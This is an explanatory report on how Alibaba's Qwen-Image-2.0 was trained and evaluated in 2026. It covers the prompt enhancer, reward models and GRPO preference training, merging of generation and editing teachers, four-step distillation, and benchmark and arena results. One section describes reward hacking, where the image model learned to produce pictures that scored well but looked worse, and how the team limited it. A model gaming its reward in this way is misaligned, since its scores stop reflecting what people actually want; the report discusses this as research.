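Adding the language model raised Qwen-Image-2.0's score by 28 points and the older image model's by about 19. Replacing the older model with Qwen-Image-2.0 added 8 points without the language model and about 17 with it. The newer model therefore made better use of the detailed prompts.

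The score fell from 45.4 to 27.8 when Qwen's own language models replaced GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.5 but no web search, the system still scored 34.3, so search explains only part of the gain.

These tasks probably make the language model seem more important than it is in everyday use. Many require solving a maths problem, finding a route through a maze or looking up the weather, which an image model can hardly do alone. The test also doesn't measure text rendering separately, and the full system does much more than the May enhancer.

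*Qwen-Image-PE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., October 2026) reports scores for a newer enhancer, also built on Qwen3.5-9B. The tests used the later image model Qwen-Image-2.1, so they don't show how well the May version worked. On the team's own general benchmark, the score rose from 54.36 with the original requests to 60.28 with the enhanced prompts. Creative generation improved by about 12 points and picture quality by only about 2, so the enhancer improved the content of the images more than their visual quality.

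Human judges also preferred the enhanced results, although they saw pictures from a much larger internal version with 397 billion parameters. In 500 comparisons with pictures made from the original requests, the enhanced version's win rate was about 35 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

Rewriting can also lower scores. The researchers trained four versions of the 9-billion-parameter enhancer, each on more detailed captions than the last, and these scored 44.65, 51.36, 55.39 and 57.31. The first two scored lower than no rewriting at all.

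The October experiments also support the idea of working backwards from captions. The large enhancer scored 61.52 when trained on captions of well-designed pictures and 59.86 when trained on prompts that a language model had expanded from short requests. Reinforcement learning then added only 0.65 points, so most of the improvement came from learning to imitate good captions.

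## May and June 2026: training on human preferences and faster generation

Supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen-Image-2.0 to predict velocities for the pictures in its dataset, but a low prediction error doesn't guarantee that people like the results. A sixth finger may add very little to the average error and still ruin a portrait. The Qwen team therefore continued with preference training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures, reward models trained on human ratings score them, and training makes high-scoring results more likely.

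The team described its training on human preferences twice. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, from May 2026, covers it briefly and shows the results only in pictures. Xu and colleagues published a full report on 25 June, with scores and a more elaborate procedure. The May report describes training the base model directly into a single improved model, while the June report describes training one model for generation and another for editing, then merging them. Both reports call the result Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, so the name may refer to two different sets of weights.

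### What the reward models score

The two accounts also differ in their reward models for editing:

| Task | Reward | What it scores | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Alignment | Whether the picture matches the prompt | May and June |
| Generation | Aesthetics | Composition, light and texture | May and June |
| Generation | Portrait | Faces, bodies, skin and hair | May and June |
| Editing | Instruction following | Whether the model made the requested change | May and June |
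| Editing | Visual consistency | Whether everything else stayed the same | May; June only in passing |
| Editing | Face identity | Whether a face still belongs to the same person | June |

For generation, Xu and colleagues put alignment with the prompt first, because a beautiful picture fails if it doesn't show what the user asked for. The alignment model checks objects and their number, then attributes such as colour, then positions, and finally actions and poses. A picture that fails the first check gets a low score whatever its other qualities. If the prompt asks for three red apples on a blue plate, a picture with two apples scores low even if every colour is right.

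The portrait model checks for faults such as a wrong number of fingers. It also scores facial attractiveness, which it learned from the human annotators' ratings. Xu and colleagues write of "the standards of human beauty" but don't describe the annotators, so it is unclear whose taste the scores reflect.

The instruction-following model receives the source picture, the instruction and the result. It separates the core of the instruction from secondary requests and checks both. The team found that a vision-language model often missed small changes to a face, so they added a separate network that converts faces into vectors and compares them. The other reward models described in June are Qwen vision-language models that the team fine-tuned to write out their reasoning before giving a score.

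Neither account lists a reward model just for rendering text, the skill Qwen-Image-2.0 is best known for. Spelling presumably counts as part of alignment, which gets more weight when a prompt asks for text.

### Single scores or ranked pairs

The team tried two kinds of human ratings, one in which annotators pick the better of two pictures and one in which they score each picture separately.

With ranked pairs, the reward model gives each picture a score R, and training reduces

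loss = log(1 + e^−(R_better − R_worse))

The loss is about 0.31 whether the better and worse pictures score 4 and 3 or 2 and 1, so the reward model learns which picture is better, but not whether either is good.

With single scores, annotators rate each picture from 1 to 5, and training reduces the squared difference between the model's score and the human one:

loss = (R − human score)²

The reward model assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 5, and R is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 3 a probability of 10%, 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 30%, then R = 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. This allows finer distinctions than whole-number scores.

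Xu and colleagues trained a reward model of each kind from the same type of network, then used each one to train the image model. The paper shows the results for three prompts: an autumn hillside, a lighthouse and a doctor in her clinic. The team judged the single-score version's pictures to be better, with finer texture and fewer faults, and used single scores for its final reward models.

The researchers' own description shows that the two sets of ratings differ in more than format, although they say format is the only difference. The prompts for the single scores came from high-quality portrait photographs, but the researchers give no such source for the pairs. The criteria also differed. Annotators who gave single scores rated quality (such as clarity, light and texture) and fidelity (such as correct structure and freedom from typical AI faults). Those who ranked pairs followed a fixed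 order of priorities: match with the prompt, distortions, texture, then beauty.

The team argues that good image models usually satisfy the first two priorities, so annotators end up choosing on texture and beauty. That is reasonable for most pairs, but when the more beautiful picture matches the prompt less well, annotators have to choose the other one, which trains the reward model to prefer the less beautiful picture. The test therefore shows that the single-score reward model worked better in these examples, but not that the format was the reason.

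### Four pictures and two rewards

Raw scores are hard to use for training because some prompts are easier than others. A score of 4 may be poor for a sunset but excellent for a crowded street scene. The team therefore used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method also used in the prompt enhancer's second round of training. GRPO compares each picture's score only with the scores of other pictures made from the same prompt.

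The result of this comparison is the picture's advantage. With several reward models k, each with a weight w_k, the advantage of picture i is

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (R_k,i − mean_k) / sd_k

where mean_k and sd_k are the average and standard deviation of that reward model's scores within the group. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the model makes four pictures from one prompt, and alignment has a weight of 0.6 and aesthetics 0.4. The alignment scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, while the aesthetics scores have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1:

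| Picture | Alignment score | Aesthetics score | Calculation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) | +0.2 |
| B | 4 | 3.3 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 | +1.0 |
| C | 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−1) | −1.0 |
| D | 2 | 3.3 | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 | −0.2 |

Training then makes pictures like B more likely and pictures like C less likely, with smaller changes for A and D.

Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a reward model with widely spread scores from dominating the total. If the program added the weighted scores without this step, the difference in aesthetics between A and B would count for 0.08 points, and the difference in alignment between B and D would count for 1.2. After the division, the aesthetics difference counts for 0.8 and the alignment difference still counts for 1.2.

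Because of the division, a difference of 0.2 on a five-point scale counts almost as much here as a clear failure to follow the prompt, even though it may be chance. The team reduces this problem by selecting prompts before training. The base model makes a group of pictures from each prompt, and the team keeps the prompt only if the best and worst combined scores are far enough apart. A prompt like the one in the table would probably stay, though, because its alignment scores differ so much.

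The weights depend on the kind of prompt. The portrait reward, for example, gets more weight for portrait prompts. In May, the team had instead described weights that changed during training.

### From scores to new weights

The advantage shows which pictures were good, but the model makes each picture in a series of denoising steps that were not scored individually. Xu and colleagues describe two existing methods for using picture-level scores to train these steps, and say their work builds on both.

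The first method, Flow-GRPO, adds a little random noise at every denoising step, so the same starting noise can lead to different pictures and each possible result of a step has a probability. An ordinary sampler always turns the same starting noise into the same picture. Training raises the probability of the steps that led to pictures with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. It also limits how much each update can gain from changing these probabilities.

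DiffusionNFT, the other method, works with an ordinary sampler. It adds noise to the finished picture, as in normal training, and converts the advantage into a number r between 0 (bad) and 1 (good). Let v be the velocity that leads to this picture and v_old the velocity that the model predicted before the update. In the simplest setting, the loss for this picture is smallest when

v_new = (2r − 1) · v + (2 − 2r) · v_old

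Suppose v_old = −1.0 and v = −1.2. For a very good picture, r = 1 and the target is −1.2, the velocity that leads to the picture. For an average one, r = 0.5 and the target remains −1.0. For a very bad one, r = 0 and the target is −0.8, which is as far from v_old in the opposite direction.

Xu and colleagues don't say which update rule they used, but they generated their training pictures with an ordinary 40-step sampler, which fits DiffusionNFT better. *On-Policy Self-Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that both methods have the same basic weakness, which is that a score for the finished picture doesn't specify how the prediction at an intermediate step should change. The paper proposes an alternative.

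Scoring is also slow because the reward models run on separate servers. The training program sends each batch of pictures to them and continues generating while it waits for the scores.

### Guidance for sampling but not for updating

Qwen-Image-2.0 normally needs classifier-free guidance to make good pictures. In preference training, guidance can come in at two points: when the model generates the pictures for scoring, and when the program computes the update. Xu and colleagues tried three combinations:

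| Guidance in sampling | Guidance in the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Training became unstable and the pictures collapsed into incoherence |
| No | No | Reward scores rose, but the model lost styles and knowledge |
| Yes | No | Training stayed stable and the model kept its abilities |

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of training the predictions with and without the prompt together. The formula for guidance suggests why this is difficult. With a guidance strength of w = 2,

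guided velocity = 3 · v_with − 2 · v_without

The program can raise the guided velocity by 0.6 by raising v_with by 0.2 or lowering v_without by 0.3. The reward models score only the guided picture, so their scores don't measure whether v_without is still a sensible prediction. The two predictions can then drift apart until their difference is no longer meaningful. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it.

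Leaving guidance out altogether caused a less obvious failure. The reward scores improved steadily while the model lost its ability to depict celebrities recognisably and imitate particular styles. Xu and colleagues think the base model needs guidance to express all its knowledge. If none of the pictures in a group shows the requested style, none can score higher for showing it.

When guidance is used only in sampling, the reward models score pictures like those a user would get. The update changes only v_with, so the program can skip the prediction made without the prompt, which saves compute. The May report had already described this solution and justified it by picture quality and lower compute use. The June report adds the two failures and illustrates them with pictures for four prompts, but gives no scores.

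### Reward hacking

A reward model only approximates human taste. If an image model trains against it for long enough, the image model can learn to produce pictures that score well but look bad, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an aesthetics model that associates fine texture with quality might give a high score to a picture with grain on every surface.

The team ran into this problem when it trained the model at all 40 denoising steps, and the pictures got worse within a few iterations. To fix this, it trained at only some of the steps, mostly early ones with a lot of noise. These steps determine the picture's layout and content, which Xu and colleagues consider a more robust target. The late steps mainly settle fine detail, and small patterns there may be an easy way to raise a score without improving the picture. The team doesn't say how many steps it kept.

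A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving too far from the original. *Flow-DPPO* (2026), a study of a related training method, explains that this discourages reward hacking and helps the model keep its earlier abilities. Xu and colleagues present such a penalty in their background section but don't say whether they used it.

Using several reward models also helps, because a picture that exploits one may lose points with another. In *Flow-OPD* (2026), Fang, Huang and colleagues compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, trained for different rewards. Training only for PickScore, a model of human preferences, raised the PickScore from 21.64 to 23.19 but lowered the score on the object test GenEval from 0.63 to 0.51.

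### Merging two teachers

Using more rewards creates a different problem, because improving one skill can damage another. Fang and colleagues added four rewards to the same model one after the other. The GenEval score reached 0.94 with the first reward, then fell to 0.89, 0.82 and 0.73 as they added rewards for text accuracy, human preference and image quality, in that order. Text accuracy also fell from 0.91 to 0.83 after the last two additions.

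Xu and colleagues expected a similar conflict between generation and editing. They therefore trained a separate model for each, then used these two models as teachers for a third, the student, which started from the base model. This is a form of distillation, and one round of it works as follows:

1. The program takes a request and selects the teacher for that task. A request for a new picture goes to the generation teacher, and a request for a change goes to the editing teacher.
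2. The student makes a picture, and the program saves the latent at every denoising step.
3. The student and the selected teacher each predict a velocity for every saved latent.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its velocities closer to the teacher's.

The loss is the sum of the squared differences over all N steps:

loss = Σ_n ‖v_student(x_n, t_n, c) − v_teacher(x_n, t_n, c)‖²

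Here x_n is the latent at step n, t_n is its noise level, and c is the prompt with any source pictures.

The reward models are no longer needed at this stage, and the student gets much more detailed feedback than a score. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image generated in 40 steps, the teacher supplies about 10.5 million target values, one for every number in the latent at every step.

The student trains on latents from its own path so that it learns to handle its own mistakes. Suppose its first step makes the picture slightly too dark. The teacher would never have produced this latent, so a student trained only on the teacher's latents would not have learned how to continue from it. By training on its own latents, the student learns what the teacher would do next from each one.

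Only the teacher uses guidance when predicting a velocity, so the student learns to produce the guided result with one prediction per step. This halves the number of passes through the transformer, from 80 to 40 for a picture with 40 steps. *GFD-OPD* (2026) explains that in the related method DiffusionOPD, the student's velocity is also guided.

Built-in guidance requires some care from users. *DanceOPD* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study of the same kind of merging, found that adding ordinary guidance on top of built-in guidance multiplies the effect. In its tests, a moderate combination worked best, and an excessive one scored 31% lower on editing.

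### The Wasserstein bound

Merging is meant to make the student's pictures, as a whole, resemble the teacher's. Xu and colleagues measure this with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is based on the smallest overall change needed to turn one collection into the other.

Suppose one number in the latent is 0.5 in half of the student's pictures and 0.7 in the other half, while in the teacher's pictures it is 0.6 and 0.9. The cheapest way is to move 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7 to 0.9. The distance is the square root of the average squared move:

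√((0.1² + 0.2²) / 2) ≈ 0.16

For whole pictures, finding the cheapest set of moves is impractical. The team therefore used an upper bound from a 2023 theorem by Benton, Deligiannidis and Doucet:

W₂ ≤ √(∫ E‖v_student − v_teacher‖² dt) · exp(∫ L_t dt)

The first factor contains the average squared difference between the velocities along the student's path. In the second, L_t measures how much the teacher's velocity can change when the latent changes slightly. Training the student doesn't change the teacher, so it can lower the bound only by reducing the first factor, which minimizing the loss does.

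The bound guarantees that the two collections are identical if the velocities match perfectly. It is less informative when they match only approximately, because the second factor can be very large. If L_t averages 5, the factor is e⁵ ≈ 148, so the bound allows a large distance between the collections even when the velocities differ only slightly. The theory explains why this loss is a sensible choice, but only tests can show how well it works. Fang and colleagues derived nearly the same loss from another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for a sampler with random noise.

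### Is merging better than mixed training?

Xu and colleagues also tried the simpler alternative of training one model on generation and editing together, with all the rewards at once. They report that this mixed training improved on the base model and that merging did better still, with sharper detail in new pictures and fewer changes to faces in edits.

The only evidence for this comparison is a set of selected images. The editing examples include a collage of one person in three poses, a studio portrait and a labeled character sheet. The report gives no benchmark scores or votes for the mixed version, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

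In a study of other models, Fang and colleagues merged teachers with different strengths and reached 0.93 on both GenEval and text accuracy. Training with mixed rewards reached 0.73 on GenEval and 0.83 on text accuracy, or 0.84 and 0.86 from a better starting point. The teachers all generated new pictures only, so the study didn't test the conflict between generation and editing.

Zhou and colleagues did combine generation and editing, using the open model Z-Image:

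| Method | Editing (GEdit-Bench) | Generation (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 4.93 | 0.832 |
| Joint training | 4.62 | 0.808 |
| DiffusionOPD, matching along the whole path | 4.95 | 0.833 |
| DanceOPD, matching at one late step | 5.35 | 0.849 |

The jointly trained model did worse than the separate models at both tasks. Matching velocities along the whole path, as the Qwen team does, preserved both skills. These results make the Qwen team's claim more credible, but they come from a different model, and the joint training differed from the mixed preference training that Xu and colleagues tried.

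They also suggest that the Qwen team's version could be improved. Zhou and colleagues got their best results by matching the velocity at a single low-noise step, because neighbouring steps in generating a picture repeat much information. The Qwen team had concentrated on high-noise steps in its preference training. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Zhou's finding, because late, low-noise steps are risky when a model can exploit a reward, and a teacher's velocity gives it less to exploit.

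### Before and after

The June report compares the base model with the final one on Qwen-Image-Bench, on which an automatic judge trained on human ratings scores pictures from 0 to 100:

| Category | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 |
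| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 |

Every category improved. Creative generation improved most even though it had no reward model of its own, while aesthetics and alignment, which each had one, improved least.

The team also reports blind votes by users. The model's Elo rating rose 78 points in text-to-image generation, from 1115 to 1193, and 93 points in editing, from 1256 to 1349. These gains mean that users would prefer the new version to the old one in about 61% of direct comparisons for generation and 63% for editing.

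All the generation categories improved, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91 points). Xu and colleagues don't name the voting site or give the number of votes. If each version had 1,000 votes, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 30 points, and both overall gains would be well above that. Each category has fewer votes, so the ranking of categories by gain is less certain.

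The scores measure the effect of the whole procedure, so they don't show how much each part, such as the choice of denoising steps or the merging, contributed.

### From 40 steps to 4

The May report also describes a separate distillation to make the model faster. The student learns to make a picture in 4 denoising steps instead of 40. Including guidance, the number of passes through the transformer falls from 80 to 4. The total time per picture falls less than 20-fold because the condition encoder and the autoencoder still have to run.

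A student with so few steps can't follow the teacher's path. The team therefore used distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains the student to produce final images statistically similar to the teacher's, regardless of the path it takes.

The student makes a picture x_θ, where θ stands for its weights. The program then mixes it with new noise at a random level t, as in ordinary training, to get the noisy picture x_t. Two other networks now judge this noisy picture. Each provides a score, which here means the direction in which the noisy picture would become more probable. The teacher provides s_real, the direction towards pictures like its own. An auxiliary network, which trains on the student's pictures all the while, provides s_fake, the direction towards pictures like the student's. The gradient for the student is

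∇_θ loss = E[(s_fake(x_t, t, c) − s_real(x_t, t, c)) · ∇_θ x_θ]

where E is the average over prompts, noise and noise levels, and ∇_θ x_θ describes how the picture changes with the student's weights. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the picture towards what is typical of the teacher and away from what is typical only of the student.

Suppose that, at some noise level, one number clusters around 0.8 for the teacher and 0.5 for the student. Both follow a normal distribution with a variance of 0.25. If the number is 0.6 in the current picture, then

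s_real = (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.8

s_fake = (0.5 − 0.6) / 0.25 = −0.4

The difference s_fake − s_real is −1.2, so training raises the number. Once the student's values also cluster around 0.8, the two scores are equal and training no longer changes the number.

Developers usually compute s_real from the teacher's guided prediction, although in theory it should come from the ordinary one. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026), a study of Alibaba's Z-Image model, calls guidance crucial for good results in large models. The Qwen team doesn't say which prediction it used, but the student makes only one pass for each of its four steps, so it has no separate pass for guidance.

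The May report is also unclear about which model was the teacher. In the text, the team names the base model, but it compares the student's pictures with ones the preference-trained model made in 40 steps. The team calls the results visually comparable but gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much quality the student lost. The report also doesn't explain how the student learned anything from preference training if the base model was its only teacher.

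### Scores for a four-step model

In June, *Qwen-Image-Flash*, a paper mostly by researchers from the same Alibaba group, supplied some of the missing information. It describes distilling Qwen-Image-2.0 into another four-step model and tests different ways of doing this.

With a preference-trained model as the only teacher, the student improved at first and then deteriorated, producing distorted shapes and less accurate content. The researchers suspect that preference training makes the teacher's range of pictures too hard for a four-step student to imitate. This makes it more plausible that the May student learned from the base model.

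Their remedy was to use the base model alone for the first three steps, which settle the structure of the picture. In the fourth step, the two teachers had equal weight:

s_real = 0.5 · s_base + 0.5 · s_preference

Two commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.5, then scored pictures for 1,800 prompts from 1 to 5. The first number in each cell is Gemini's score and the second is GPT's:

| Model | Passes | Portraits | Text-heavy pictures | Average |
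|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 | 3.64 / 4.30 | 3.08 / 3.73 | 3.41 / 4.09 |
| Preference-trained model | 80 | 3.82 / 4.47 | 3.41 / 3.88 | 3.74 / 4.26 |
| Four steps, generation only | 4 | 3.81 / 4.41 | 3.00 / 3.75 | 3.56 / 4.15 |
| Four steps, with editing | 4 | 3.85 / 4.37 | 3.14 / 3.76 | 3.65 / 4.16 |

The average also includes landscapes. The preference-trained model in this table has the same name as the one in the June report but is a specialised teacher, so it still needs 80 passes.

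The two judges, Gemini and GPT, both scored the preference-trained model above the base model on text-heavy pictures, so preference training appears to have improved text as well. The final four-step model kept only about a fifth of that improvement. On portraits, it kept all of the gain by Gemini's scores and about 40% by GPT's. On average, it scored above the base model with a twentieth of the passes.

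Training on more text-heavy prompts didn't solve the problem. The developers distilled two student models on 20,000 prompts each, one using prompts for text-heavy pictures and the other using prompts for portraits. Gemini scored their text-heavy pictures, giving the text-trained student 1.97 and the portrait-trained student 3.12. The developers therefore used portrait prompts for the generation half of the final model's training data and editing examples for the other half.

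In editing, the final model scored higher than its multi-step editing teacher with Gemini as the judge (2.97 against 2.77) and slightly lower with GPT (3.41 against 3.44). The developers still list small errors in written text and some leftover noise as weaknesses. The official Turbo version of the later Qwen-Image-2.1 takes eight steps, according to *eDMD* (2026).

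## How well the model performs: tests from April to October 2026

By mid-2026, the name Qwen-Image-2.0 covered several sets of weights, including a base model, a preference-trained model and two models that need only four denoising steps. Most testers used a model called Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, so a score is only useful if it's clear which model it is for.

### Which version each test used

Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is almost certainly the preference-trained model, because the same six scores are published for both. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the scores for "Qwen Image 2.0 Pro" with Chinese prompts, and Xu and colleagues list the same ones, to two decimal places, for the model they call Qwen-Image-2.0-RL.

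Chen and colleagues reprinted these scores in their report on LLaDA-Image. They say they generally took their rivals' results from published reports, so this was not a new test. Their report also has tables for LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K, two of the text tests that Qwen used for its first image model. The newest Qwen model in those tables is Qwen-Image-2512, from December 2025, which scored 0.956 for long English texts and 0.965 for long Chinese ones. Those scores don't reliably show how well Qwen-Image-2.0 would do.

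| Test | Date in 2026 | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 April | A dated Pro version |
| Qwen's picture comparisons | May | "Qwen-Image-2.0", with no further detail |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | May | Pro |
| Votes reported by Xu and colleagues | June | The model before and after preference training |
| UltraText Bench | October | Pro, with no date |

The Pro version of Qwen-Image-2.0 came fifth among 18 models on Qwen-Image-Bench with Chinese prompts. The base model's overall score of 55.23 would have put it ninth.

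### Ninth place on LMArena

According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the Pro version ranked ninth in text-to-image generation on LMArena on 22 April and first among Chinese models. It had 1168 points from 5,122 votes, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had 1507. At that gap, voters would prefer GPT-Image-2's picture in about 88 of 100 direct comparisons.

Qwen's rating is based on 5,122 votes and has a margin of error of about 10 points. That could change its rank by a place or two if the models near it have similar ratings, but it is too small to explain the gap between Qwen and GPT-Image-2.

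The Qwen team writes that its model "reaches the top tier" and beat Nano Banana, an older Google model. But Qwen-Image-2.0 lost seven out of eight comparisons with a rival, so it isn't in the same tier as that rival. The gap had looked much smaller in February on Alibaba's own AI Arena, where Qwen-Image-2.0 was 21 points behind the leader, but GPT-Image-2 was not among the top models there at the time.

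In June, Xu and colleagues published ratings of 1115 before preference training and 1193 after it. These may also come from LMArena, since the April rating lies between them. If so, the June model was rated 25 points higher than the April one. Voters would still have preferred GPT-Image-2 to the June model about 86% of the time if GPT-Image-2's rating had stayed the same.

The June model reached 1349 points in editing. Xu and colleagues don't give its rank or its competitors' ratings, so the score shows that the model improved but not how it compares with other editing models.

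### How Qwen-Image-Bench scores a picture

Votes on LMArena record which picture someone preferred but not why, which Qwen-Image-Bench is meant to explain. It has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. The language models Qwen3-Max and ChatGPT-5.2 drafted the prompts, and professional artists rejected or rewrote the weak ones.

The benchmark has five main categories: quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. These divide into 23 abilities and then into 56 criteria, such as text accuracy, 3D space or facial expression. For each criterion that applies to a picture, a judge model gives one of three grades:

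- Fail (0 points) for a clear defect that noticeably harms the picture
- Pass (60 points) if there is no visible defect
- Excel (100 points) for exceptional work

The program averages the points for each ability, then averages the ability scores in each category, and finally averages the categories. For example, a poster that excels in text accuracy (100), passes in text layout (60) and fails in font choice (0) scores (100 + 60 + 0)/3 ≈ 53 for text rendering.

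Text rendering is one of six abilities under creative generation, which is one of five categories. If a prompt tests all of them, text rendering makes up 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30 of the overall score. The overall ranking is therefore a very poor measure of text rendering, the skill for which Qwen-Image-2.0 is best known.

The judge, Q-Judger, is a version of the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B. Li and colleagues trained it on more than 130,000 pictures rated by 80 annotators, all graduates of art academies. At least three annotators rated each picture, without knowing which model had made it.

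To check the judge, senior experts rated pictures from all 18 models on a scale from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues then compared the experts' ranking of the models with the judge's, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For Chinese prompts, the squared differences add up to 74, so

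ρ = 1 − 6 · 74 / (18 · 323) ≈ 0.92

For English prompts, the correlation is 0.90. The correlations are high, but they apply to the ranking of whole models. A judge can rank 18 models well on average and still misjudge many individual pictures, and the correlation doesn't measure how reliably the judge notices a misspelled word.

### Fifth among 18 models

| Category | Chinese prompts | Place | English prompts | Place | GPT Image 2, Chinese prompts |
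|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 54.39 | 6 | 55.16 | 4 | 58.65 |
| Aesthetics | 58.67 | 7 | 60.36 | 5 | 67.53 |
| Alignment | 59.28 | 5 | 57.86 | 6 | 65.85 |
| Real-world fidelity | 51.83 | 6 | 53.06 | 6 | 57.38 |
| Creative generation | 64.94 | 6 | 63.59 | 6 | 75.23 |
| Overall | 57.84 | 5 | 57.90 | 5 | 64.69 |

GPT Image 2 leads in every category. Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro follow, with Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro in fifth place. Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro ranks fifth because its results are consistent, even though it is sixth or lower in most of the categories with Chinese prompts. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 is just behind it, with slightly better results in real-world fidelity and creative generation but lower picture quality.

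Qwen leads Seedream 5.0 by only 0.62 points with Chinese prompts and 0.10 with English ones. The comparison may also overstate this lead, because Li and colleagues cite the page for the Lite version as their source for Seedream 5.0.

The human experts' scores differed more than the judge's. They gave GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10 out of 10, Nano Banana 2.0 8.71 and Nano Banana Pro 8.63. GPT Image 1.5 was well behind with 7.43, followed by Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro with 6.99 and Seedream 5.0 with 6.44. The experts put Qwen more than 1.6 points below both Nano Banana models, compared with only a small gap in the judge's scores.

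They also saw a great deal of progress within the Qwen series. The first Qwen-Image got 2.70 and Qwen-Image-2512 got 5.45.

Rendering text is one of the model's best areas. It scored 73 for text accuracy with Chinese prompts, behind Seedream 5.0 (81) and GPT Image 2 (79) but 11 points above the average of the three models ranked second to fourth overall. It scored 89.4 for drawing storyboards, nearly level with GPT Image 2 at 89.8.

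Li and colleagues call text accuracy one of the model's weaker areas in one passage, but elsewhere they list it among the areas where the model beats higher-ranked models. The scores support the second description better.

However, the published score of 73 is an average that different mixes of results could produce. The model would get about 73 points if no picture failed and a third of them excelled, or if 27% failed and the rest excelled. The score is therefore not the percentage of words or pictures that were correct.

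### Bodies, animals and physical contact

On five of the 56 criteria, even the best model scored below 44. For such low scores, the grading scale does give a minimum number of failures. A picture that doesn't fail gets at least 60 points, so

share of pictures that failed ≥ 1 − score/60

| Criterion | Best of 18 models | Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro | Minimum share of Qwen's pictures that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
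| Anatomical fidelity | 20.9 | 10.9 | 82% |
| Physical logic | 31.9 | 20.0 | 67% |
| Animals | 42.6 | 29.8 | 50% |
| Objects | 41.9 | 33.4 | 44% |
| Contact interaction | 43.3 | 38.2 | 36% |

The shares cover only pictures where the criterion applies. For example, the judge marks anatomy as not applicable in a landscape without people.

Li and colleagues think these failures have a common cause. Image models learn how things look, but these criteria also require some knowledge of how things work, such as where a joint bends or how a hand supports a cup. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with the same models doing well at lighting, colour and camera styles.

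The criteria are also strict. GPT Image 2 scored highest for physical logic, but at least 47% of its pictures still failed. The experts gave the same model 9.48 out of 10 for quality, so many of the faults that the judge marks must be small enough for an expert to forgive when rating the whole picture.

### A test by the model's own makers

Alibaba built both the model and the benchmark, and many of the same people worked on both. They chose what to test, hired the annotators and trained the judge. Li and colleagues recommend using the judge's scores to improve image models. If the Qwen team had done this, its model would have had an advantage over its rivals. Xu and colleagues don't report doing so, but their reward models, like the judge, are Qwen vision-language models trained on human ratings, and they may reward some of the same qualities.

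The results show no obvious favouritism. Four American models rank above Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro, and the first Qwen-Image is 16th. The judge and the experts both place Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro fifth, but the judge places Qwen-Image-2512 12th and the experts place it eighth. The experts worked for the same project, so their rankings are only a partial check.

Preference training raised the model's score on Qwen-Image-Bench by 2.61 points and its arena rating, which comes from blind user votes, by 78 points. The rise in both suggests that the benchmark's judge was not just scoring some quirk of Qwen's training, which would have given blind voters no reason to prefer the new version.

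This supports using the benchmark to measure progress between two versions of the same model. It is weaker evidence for the benchmark's ranking of different companies' models, because the votes that Xu and colleagues report compare only versions of Qwen. LMArena also ranked GPT Image 2 far ahead, and Qwen as the best Chinese model in the spring. It is therefore safe to conclude that Qwen is behind the leading American models, but not that it narrowly leads Seedream 5.0.

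### Eight comparisons chosen by the Qwen team

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* also shows pictures from several models side by side. Alibaba's team discusses eight of these comparisons in detail and considers Qwen-Image-2.0 the best in all of them.

Two of the tests involve Chinese text in new pictures. One prompt asks for a scholar beside a stream, with the full text of the *Orchid Pavilion Preface* in the picture. GPT-Image-2 wrote very small characters with frequent errors, Nano Banana Pro repeated some passages, and Wan2.7 Pro, another Alibaba model, wrote something unrelated. The team reports "negligible errors" for its own model.

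The other prompt describes a winter street in Beijing with twelve pieces of text, including shop signs, a red seal, a neon sign, a snowman's blackboard and the back of a passing rider's jacket. Together they advertise Qwen-Image-2.0, with phrases such as "smaller model, faster speed". GPT-Image-2 rendered the main signs correctly but filled the vertical posters with gibberish. Wan2.7 Pro put the rider's text at the bottom of the picture like a subtitle. According to the team, only Qwen-Image-2.0 rendered all the text correctly and in the right place.

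In two portrait comparisons, the text is less prominent. In one, an elderly couple sit in a pub in front of a sign, and the man's head is meant to hide the last letter of "SERVED". Two models instead wrote "SERVE(D)", with the brackets. In the other, a couple embrace on a station platform while a train rushes past. Nano Banana Pro painted a large "1680" on the train, although the prompt didn't ask for it.

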